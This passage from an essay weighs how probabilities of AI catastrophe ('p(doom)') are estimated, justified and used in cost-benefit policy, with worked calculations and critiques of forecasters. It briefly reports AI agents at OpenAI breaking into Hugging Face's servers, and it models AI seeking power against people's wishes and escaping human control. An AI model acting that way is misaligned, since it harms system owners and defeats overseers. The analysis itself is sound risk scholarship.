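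There is no evidence that a probability changed an official decision in any of these cases. Some official documents avoid probabilities altogether. The International AI Safety Report, for example, which a large panel of experts writes for governments, describes the panel's disagreement about loss of control in words.

### A label for a person's outlook

In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that she was an optimist about AI and that her p(doom) was 15%. She was comparing herself with other people who think about AI, some of whom give 50% or more, so 15% was fairly optimistic. There is no evidence that her estimate affected anything the commission did. Three years later Hubinger gave a figure that may have been lower than Khan's, and much of the public took it as a reason for panic.

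The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. If so, people may choose a number partly to show which group they belong to. Axios made a related point about Hubinger's post, noting that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but hardly anyone would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Using a number as a label does little harm while everyone understands it that way, but it causes problems when somebody takes the 15% from the interview and uses it in a calculation.

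### An input to costs and benefits

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure is based on how much money people will give up for a small reduction in their risk of death. If someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they value their life at $1,000 × 10,000, or $10 million.

The same method can give a rough limit on what to spend against AI catastrophe:

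justified cost per person = risk × share of the risk removed × value of a life

The two sides of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and 20%. Suppose that such a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that a policy would remove a tenth of the risk. The policy is then worth

0.0012 × 0.1 × $10,000,000 = $1,200 a person

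to the sceptics, and

0.20 × 0.1 × $10,000,000 = $200,000 a person

to the worried side. The first sum is affordable. The second is more than twice what the American economy produces per person in a year, and it shows the limits of this arithmetic. People reveal the $10 million value when they pay to avoid small risks, and they would not go on paying at the same rate until they had nothing left to live on.

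*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, models a society that faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a period, normally ten years. Until then, the society divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk, and each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. Jones starts with a 1% risk. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

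The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which adds up to 1.58 years of GDP over ten years. Each year's worth of GDP spent halves the remaining removable risk, so about a third of the original removable risk is left (0.5 to the power of 1.58). The removable risk falls from 0.5 to 0.17 percentage points, and the total risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. Jones gets this result without counting future generations.

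Changing one assumption at a time gives these answers:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| Money can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |

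The size of the risk matters, but so does how much of it money can remove. A fourfold change in the risk, from 0.5% to 2%, multiplies the answer by 2.8. A fourfold change in the removable share, from 20% to 80%, multiplies it by 3.5. (The answer falls in the last row because less money is enough to do the job.)

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the main inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

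At the sceptics' 0.12% risk, and with Jones's other starting assumptions, his equation gives zero spending, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. At 20% it gives spending of about 46% of GDP a year, though 20% is far above the risks Jones tested. The zero depends on his assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. If it could remove more than about three-quarters, some spending would be worthwhile even at 0.12%.

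Nobody has measured how well spending reduces the risk of extinction from AI, and Jones's results depend heavily on what he assumes about it. He also gives a rough lower bound, in which 1% more spending reduces the risk by only 0.01% of its level. With a 1% risk and a life worth 180 years of average consumption, the ratio of safety spending to consumption is then

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

or 1.8%. The full model starts with the same 1% risk and reaches 15.8% of GDP, mainly because in that model 1% more spending reduces the risk by about 0.28% of its level.

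Jones quotes the 5% and 10% medians from surveys of AI researchers to show that experts take the danger seriously, but he does not put them into his model. He chooses 1% instead, as a cautious starting point.

### The size of a risk and the change a policy makes

The total risk matters most when deciding whether to build something at all. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner study that decision for transformative AI in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They assume that the AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year but might cause extinction as soon as it took over. On their main assumptions, a planner acting for everyone's benefit should develop the AI only if that risk is below 0.28%.

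The planner still has to choose the right probability. The tournament superforecasters' 0.225% estimate for extinction by 2100 is under the limit, but their 1% estimate, which assumes that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, is well over it. The conditional estimate is closer to what the planner needs, because the planner is asking what happens if people build the technology. A reader who saw only the 0.225% would conclude that the risk is within the limit.

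Growiec and Prettner also estimate how much society should pay to guarantee a good outcome if nobody can stop AI development. Even at the very low risk they attribute to Yann LeCun, their answer is at least 10% of consumption every year. A policy that removed only a tenth of the risk would be worth much less.

Suppose a safety law would cost $5,000 per person and a life is valued at $10 million. The law is worth passing if it reduces each person's risk of death from AI by at least 0.05 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 20% needs to think the law would remove at least 1/400 of it, while someone who puts it at 0.12% needs to think the law would remove about 42%. The first person will usually be easier to persuade, but they should oppose the law if they think it would remove only a thousandth of the risk, because it would then be worth $2,000 to them. The second person should support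 the law if they think it would remove half the risk, because it would then be worth $6,000 to them.

A policy can also make things worse. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence in the United States and, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, direct the government to seek bans elsewhere. This might greatly reduce the risk if other countries agreed, but if they refused, the main effect might be to give less careful developers the lead. Believing that the risk is 20% doesn't help someone decide which outcome is more likely.

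Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government has to justify its policies to the people who lose by them, such as companies hurt by limits on releasing AI models openly. They think today's probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable for this. Even a probability that everyone accepted would not be enough to justify the limits, because the companies could still ask how far the limits would reduce it.

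The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts come closer to an answer. Its experts' median probabilities of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 were 5% if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. If a policy could turn rapid progress into slow progress, and the change of speed explained the whole four-point gap, an average person's risk of death would fall by 0.4 percentage points, assuming a tenth of people died in each catastrophe. That reduction is worth $40,000. A government would have to subtract whatever people lost by getting the benefits of AI later. It would also have to estimate whether the policy would slow progress at all, which the panel's two scenarios don't cover.

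## The case for requiring an explanation

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. It has to give those people reasons. If a government restricts AI because of a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, officials must be able to explain the 10%. Officials did not produce the number, so the forecaster has to explain it.

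A probability of catastrophe used to justify a ban on releasing an AI model needs an explanation because the company can't ignore the ban, whereas readers can ignore published odds on a horse race. Narayanan and Kapoor think explanation matters most when a policy imposes large burdens and some people bear much more of them than others. Their example is restricting open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The people who benefit from these models would be making a sacrifice to prevent a danger that many of them do not believe in.

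The argument covers only numbers that governments use. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to these forecasts as academic work or as guidance for private companies. They do not want forecasters to stop publishing, and they hold policymakers responsible for misusing the results. They want each forecast to come with "a clear explanation of the process used and evidence considered". They praise the 2022 tournament for its transparency even though its forecasters explained their forecasts only in words, so they are asking for roughly the third level of disclosure. They want policymakers to ignore surveys that only add up researchers' answers. These demands would set a rule for the evidence that governments use, without placing a legal duty on forecasters.

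### What a forecaster could offer as support

Most estimates of risk, such as an insurer's, are based on past cases. Someone has to decide which cases are similar enough to count, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Gold similarly points out that epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to work from during the COVID pandemic.

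A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such a system.

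Without cases or a theory, a forecaster has to rely on judgement, and readers have to decide whether to trust the forecaster. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, says that Hubinger's 10%, for example, was backed by his reputation instead of data. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with a seventeenth-century probability that anyone could check by repeating the calculation from the same sources.

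Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can support a probability of extinction from AI the way an insurer supports a premium, but parts of the estimate can have better support than the whole. They themselves favour forecasts of AI milestones, such as economic effects, because forecasters can build up a record on them. A probability of catastrophe may combine a well-supported estimate of when AI will reach some ability with a guess about what it will do next, and readers need an explanation to tell which is which.

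### Whether a track record can expose exaggerated risks

A forecaster who cannot explain a number might still point to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a track record cannot show whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and a set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G says 1% even when the true probability is one in a million. They ask how many forecasts F would need to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

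The number of forecasts needed to detect this kind of exaggeration depends on the scoring rule, the formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who said 1% scores −4.6 if the event happens and −0.01 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower Brier score is better. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that detection would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that the exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

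Their calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events. Luck then hides F's tiny advantage, because one of them may have faced more surprising outcomes. On that assumption their figures are, if anything, too low, since keeping the constants they drop gives about two billion and two trillion. But a tournament can give everyone the same questions. F and G would then make identical forecasts for 99% of the events, and their scores on those events would cancel out.

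Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. The two forecasters differ only when an event's true probability, *p*, is below ε. Under the logarithmic score, F's lead on such an event is

ln(*p*/ε) if it happens

ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)) if it does not

The first is negative, because G gave the event a higher probability. The second is positive but small, about ε − *p*. If we weight them by their probabilities, *p* and 1 − *p*, and average over all values of *p* from 0 to ε, the average lead is about ε/4, or 0.0025. Only one event in a hundred is of this kind, so the average lead over all events is 0.000025.

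The average of the squared lead is also about ε/4 for events below 1%, and so 0.000025 over all events. The standard deviation, which measures how much the lead varies from event to event, is the square root of that, 0.005. After *N* events, F's expected total lead is 0.000025 × *N*, with a standard deviation of 0.005 × √*N*. F has about a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which requires

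*N* = (1.645 × 0.005 ÷ 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000

If every event has a true probability below 1%, the average lead is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so

*N* = (1.645 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0025)² ≈ 1,080

The same steps work for the Brier score, with an average lead of ε³/3 over all events and a standard deviation of ε²/√3.

| Scoring rule | Different events (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Same events | Same events, all below 1% |
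|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | About 100 million | 108,000 | 1,080 |
| Brier | About 1 trillion | 81,000 | 810 |

The last two columns slightly understate the number of forecasts needed. Only about five of the 1,080 improbable events would happen, and the normal approximation behind the 1.645 is rough with so few. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 140,000 forecasts, or 1,400 if all the events are below 1%. Even 140,000 is about 700 times smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million.

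Gross exaggeration is easier to catch. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1% had been right, the chance of that would have been 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testing a forecast of 0.1% equally well would take about 3,000 such events.

Scores can show that a forecaster exaggerates small risks, but they can't establish a forecaster's track record on AI catastrophe. That would require waiting for the outcomes of a thousand or more improbable events. A thousand questions about AI accidents in the same year would not be a thousand separate tests, because one faulty model could cause many of the accidents. Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that AIRO, the dashboard of forecasts by AI models, also covers losses as small as a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people can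 observe. Those forecasts will build up a record on AI. That record may not cover rare events, though, because LEAP's experts thought AI would probably cause some smaller disaster by 2050.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections still holds after the recalculation. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, that record would give little reason to believe it. A record of predicting rare bank failures or floods would likewise be weak support for a forecast about superintelligence.

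They also argue that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they think a forecaster with a wide range should rationally report the higher end. In a footnote, they give a more exact answer, the mean of the range. Someone who finds 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting 3.7%. That is well above the middle value, but it is not an exaggeration, because it is the right figure for calculating expected deaths. But nine-tenths of it comes from the 10% case, and a reader who sees only "3.7%" cannot know that.

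### What a written model adds

People who build explicit models want forecasters to publish numbers for the steps in their reasoning as well as a written explanation. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive version of an argument by Joe Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong in turn. Readers can change the probability of each step and see how the result changes.

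A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this helps. Each result is the product of the three probabilities before it, and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Forecaster | Somebody builds very capable AI | It seeks power against people's wishes | People fail to stop it | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Ben | 60% | 5% | 40% | 1.2% |
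| Carla | 60% | 20% | 10% | 1.2% |

Ana's and Ben's results differ tenfold, but the two disagree only about whether the AI would seek power, so they can focus on that question. Ben and Carla would publish the same overall probability for different reasons. If experiments persuaded both of them that the chance of AI seeking power was 50%, Ben's result would rise to 12% and Carla's to only 3%.

Writing out the steps also exposes inconsistencies. If Ana had been telling people 5%, she would have to change that figure or one of her steps. The same is true of evidence that has not arrived yet, because today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. Suppose she sees a 25% chance that AI systems will fail some safety test by 2030, and says that a failure would raise her estimate from 12% to 30%. A pass must then lower it to 6%, since

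0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 6% = 12%

If she says that a pass would not reassure her at all, her numbers conflict.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, asked the two camps in an adversarial collaboration to look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would, on average, change their beliefs the most. The answers let people check whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would, which is useful because nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to act on it.

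*A Model-based Approach* also describes a dispute in which a model appears to have led to agreement. For decades, oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies could not agree on what to do with the oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. The Rigs-to-Reefs project built a model that focused the discussion on specific assumptions and objectives. Of the 22 organisations involved, 20 then backed the same plan, and the state legislature made it law. This is encouraging, but the account comes from people who favour modelling, and there is no way to know whether the groups would have agreed without the model. The dispute was also about platforms that already existed, unlike an AI catastrophe.

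Modelling has a cost for people who don't accept the model's structure. When other researchers reviewed Carlsmith's argument, a few left steps blank because they were reluctant to divide the problem his way. A rule that made everyone fill in the same steps would either exclude such people or push them into giving numbers they did not believe. Every model also leaves something out. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, no model can calculate the probability that it is itself wrong, so the forecaster has to add a judgement about that. Disclosure would let readers see how large the addition was. (Whether writing out a model also makes the estimate more accurate is a separate question.)

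Even a forecaster who rejects every existing model can say what the estimate is about. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, suggests treating risk as the probability of a hazard, multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. He complains that people name the hazard only as "AI", which is far too vague for a discussion of human extinction. A forecaster could answer this complaint in a few sentences, without producing any new numbers.

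### Narayanan and Kapoor's later work

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor again rejected these probabilities and added that policymakers can't be sure whether some policies would raise or lower the danger. They therefore prefer measures that people with different values can accept and that do no harm if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. They think greater transparency is one of the measures that help in any case. They mostly have AI developers in mind, but the same reasoning would cover a company that publishes a probability of catastrophe.

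The 2025 essay calls the risk of catastrophically misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. It compares this risk with the asteroid YR4, which early in 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further observations settled the question. The comparison supports the essay's case for explanation more than its case for setting these probabilities aside, because astronomers could show how they had reached 2%, and the figure was useful even though the true answer might have been zero. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the idea that policymakers can set speculative risks apart and give them low priority.

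By May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were describing the burden of justification as a matter of degree. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accept that governments sometimes have to act before harm occurs. They set a higher bar for a measure that

- restricts people because of harm that nobody has yet demonstrated;
- falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm; or
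- bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

On this view, the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. Voluntary testing of models before release ranks low on the scale, while a licensing system for AI models is much more serious. A rough explanation of a probability might therefore be enough to support more testing but not a ban.

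Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation in November. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously. They give no probability of catastrophe, but they plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor had written that little evidence could change anyone's mind about existential risk from AI. The new tests could provide such evidence, at least for forecasters who think self-improvement is a necessary step towards catastrophe. Readers can identify those forecasters only if they have published the steps in their models.

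### Who has to justify a number

If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that it is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor do not always apply this to themselves. They write that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts the limit for optimism at around 0.015%. Past cases, theory and track records don't support that limit any better than they support 15%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, though they think nobody can estimate that risk. Their 2025 essay does give reasons that critics can dispute, including that controls would leave society relying on a single point of failure.

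The Cosmos Institute reports that the investor Marc Andreessen puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0%. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence could raise that estimate, because zero odds multiplied by any number are still zero. Anyone who publishes 0% therefore needs a very good explanation.

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor defend examining high estimates more closely than low ones. They say people use high estimates to argue for limits on freedom, so those who want the limits must justify their numbers. They would examine low estimates just as closely if anyone used those to argue for restrictions.

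This argument is partly persuasive, because governments can compel people and forecasters can't. But the people AI might kill have not agreed to the risk. They can reasonably reject the belief that superintelligence will be safe, just as a developer can reject the belief that it will be deadly. The principle about controversial beliefs therefore does not settle which side must prove its case. In other fields, developers often have to prove theirs. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, even though this restricts the company before anyone has been hurt.

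The May 2026 essay's test of direct responsibility also works against Narayanan and Kapoor in the case Hubinger described. If a criminal misuses a model, the developer can say that somebody else caused the harm, but a company that builds a superintelligence and loses control of it is directly responsible.

The decision not to regulate AI also depends on probabilities. *Radical Optionality* warns that governments are tempted to delay when they are uncertain, and that delay has its own risks. The $5,000 safety law in the earlier example is worth its cost if it reduces each person's risk of death by at least 0.05 percentage points. If the law would halve the risk of everyone dying, it is worth its cost when that risk is at least 0.1%. Someone who accepts the other figures but opposes the law as too expensive is therefore relying on an estimate below 0.1%, even if they never state one. An AI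 company that lobbies against the law on those grounds should have to explain why it thinks the risk is so low, just as a campaigner who quotes 10% should have to explain that figure.

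## The case against a requirement, and the case for no number at all

A duty to explain could leave the public with less information. An expert required to write out the reasoning behind "10%" may withhold the number, or may say "a serious risk" instead, which nobody can check later. Defenders of free judgement want such experts to be able to publish a probability without explaining it. Opponents of headline numbers argue instead that even a well-documented p(doom) would answer a bad question.

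### The defence of unexplained judgement

The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines experts who study every plan for landing people on Mars by 2050 and find serious faults in all of them. They judge how the faults add up without building a mathematical model. If their leader reports that a landing is "unlikely", a space agency can't tell whether she means 5% or 25%, and it might plan differently for each. Alexander sees no reason for her to withhold the number just because she reached it informally. He points out that even people who build models have to decide informally how far to trust each one.

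Numbers also let readers see opinion change. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. Readers could see the danger growing without knowing any forecaster's reasons. Afterwards they could judge the forecasters by their numbers, which they couldn't have done if the forecasters had only called an invasion "possible", because that word is compatible with either outcome.

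Experts may also know more than they can write down. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people have a limited ability to explain their intuitions. Someone who has spent years training AI models may have noticed many small things about how they fail and be unable to list them. If only written reasoning counted, fluent writers would have an advantage over better-informed people. But intuition becomes reliable through feedback. A doctor finds out which patients got worse, and an AI researcher finds out how today's models behave. Nobody has had feedback on superintelligence, so this argument works better for the early steps of a forecast than for the last one.

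Alexander also denies that a probability has to show how much its author knows. He would give a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, and the same for a coin that he thinks is biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence he has can ask him. That is reasonable in a conversation, but the millions of people who saw Hubinger's post could not all ask him, and the answer can matter a great deal. Suppose each coin lands heads three times in a row. The fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads. If every degree of bias was equally plausible at the start, the other coin's chance of heads is now

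(3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 80%

Two forecasters who both say 10% may revise their estimates by very different amounts after the next AI accident. A government deciding whether to wait for more evidence needs to know how much that evidence could change those estimates.

Alexander compares saying that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. In both cases, the listener learns that well-informed people found some arguments convincing, and can go and read those arguments. This works only if the expert has published their reasons, as Bengio has. Climatologists also largely agree with one another, while AI experts' estimates differ too much for a reader to defer to all of them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates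 of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

### What an explanation could cost an insider

A number can be safer to publish than the reasons behind it. An employee of an AI company who posts "10%" reveals nothing about unreleased models, but an honest explanation might include test results that the employer considers secret. A duty to explain would force the employee to break a confidentiality rule, give a vague explanation or say nothing.

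A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 gives some idea of the danger. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust", saying they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to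 do with safety concerns or speaking out.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and none of the three lost a job for publishing a probability. But on either account the trouble came from sharing information, and a duty to explain would require insiders to share more. The researchers also said they feared that the way people talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, even a bare number has become harder to publish. A requirement only for companies would avoid most of this problem and might help employees, who could then discuss reasons their employer had already made public.

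A rule about numbers would also penalise people for being precise, because they could avoid it by not giving any. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states that the default path of AI development has an "unacceptably high likelihood" of leading to extinction. LeCun calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Neither statement contains a number, so both would be exempt, while Hubinger would have to justify his "more than 10%". A company that called the risk negligible or never mentioned it would also be exempt.

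If the rule also covered verbal estimates such as "negligible", it would apply to nearly every public remark about the dangers of AI, including the reassuring ones. This is a strong objection to a rule for everyone who speaks publicly. It is much weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal, which concerns only the evidence that governments use, because an official can ask for the reasons behind "negligible" as easily as those behind 10%.

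### Whether a good record can replace a model

A forecaster who can't explain a number might ask readers to trust a record of past success. Alexander's example is Samotsvety, a team that wins forecasting contests. Samotsvety might give a 17% chance that Congress will impeach a president. Alexander would expect events to which the team gives 17% to happen about 17% of the time, and other good forecasters, working independently, to reach a similar figure. He would also expect the team to adjust the figure by sensible amounts when news arrives, and a firm that relied on such numbers to do better over the years than one that guessed. A client can therefore use the 17% without seeing the reasoning.

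AI systems now have a similar record. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. The best system, made by Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Some of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market and forecasting-site questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

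Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 50, and one who is always certain and always right scores 100. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. The best AI systems have matched the best humans, but both are much closer to guesswork than to perfect foresight.

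In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, from individuals working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers. Good Judgment also objects that anyone could settle some of the supposed market questions from sports databases or climate records, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo. It says that decision-makers ask about less familiar situations with little data. It also says that GPT-4.5's forecasts in an earlier test correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so an AI system can look skilful by copying. The institute acknowledges that the baseline is old and plans to collect new human forecasts.

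Other evidence supports the institute. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By August 2026, as de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest, and he had changed his mind. (He works with a company that makes one of these agents.)

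Matching superforecasters is less useful if superforecasters are poor at the subject in question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* assesses 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers are now known. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on particular tests. The groups gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
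|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. If the four outcomes were unrelated, a reader could multiply the ratios:

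2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

Someone who began by trusting both groups equally should then have favoured the experts by 65 to 1 on questions like these. But the outcomes were related, because faster AI progress made all of them more likely, so the evidence is considerably weaker than 65 to 1. It still counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 claim that anyone who gave these forecasts weight should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'.

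The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology, for example. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and that happened to be right for AI.

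Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. In September OpenAI published a solution to one of them that its AI had found. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checks 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve such a problem in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

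Todd chose which forecasts to check, and forecasters look more accurate in other selections. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median answers to one survey were mostly close. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median was 20 percentage points too low. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research output. Forecasters have therefore been too cautious mainly about what AI systems can do, which matters most for catastrophe.

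A perfect record of forecasting AI progress would still leave most of the question open. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about improbable events that did not happen. The same rule would predict each year that no AI catastrophe would occur, and it would be right until one happened.

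The misses do show that superforecasters need to correct one input, timing. But even when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 was only 1%, against the experts' 6%. The remaining disagreement is about what happens after such AI arrives, and neither group has a track record of forecasting that.

A good record of predicting AI progress is not enough reason to trust someone's probability of catastrophe. Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about progress, and that things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. If that record were enough, readers would have to prefer Amodei's 25% to the superforecasters' estimates, even though nobody knows exactly what event the 25% refers to.

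An unexplained number also fails the tests Alexander himself applied to Samotsvety's 17%. Nobody can check whether estimates of AI catastrophe are calibrated. Good forecasters do not converge on one figure either. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration were at 20% and 0.12%, and few participants in the tournament changed their minds. A good record is a reason to listen to a forecaster, but it isn't enough to determine which number to use on this subject.

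### Objections to the headline number

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has been warning about extinction from AI for longer than almost anyone, but he dislikes p(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he gives five reasons:

- a useful probability is conditional on what people do;
- people who give the same number may have wildly different models of the danger;
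- intuitions about the risk are rough, and forcing them into a percentage may distort them;
- most people have not had the training in calibration that would make their number meaningful;
- the number works as a badge of identity, like an astrological sign, which makes it harder to think calmly about the facts.

A calculation makes the third reason clearer. Yudkowsky describes such intuitions as rough log-odds, so a person may sense the odds only to within some multiple. Suppose someone's best guess is odds of 1 to 9, or 10%, but the odds could be ten times lower or higher. The probability could then be anywhere from 1.1% (odds of 1 to 90) to 53% (odds of 10 to 9). Publishing that range would deal with the problem, and the post recommends ranges for most people. But a range doesn't address the other four reasons, and Yudkowsky's complaint about training applies much more to survey respondents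 than to superforecasters.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, declined to give his p(doom) when an interviewer asked for it. He was not very confident in his answer, and he thought the habit of demanding quick estimates gives them more importance than they deserve.

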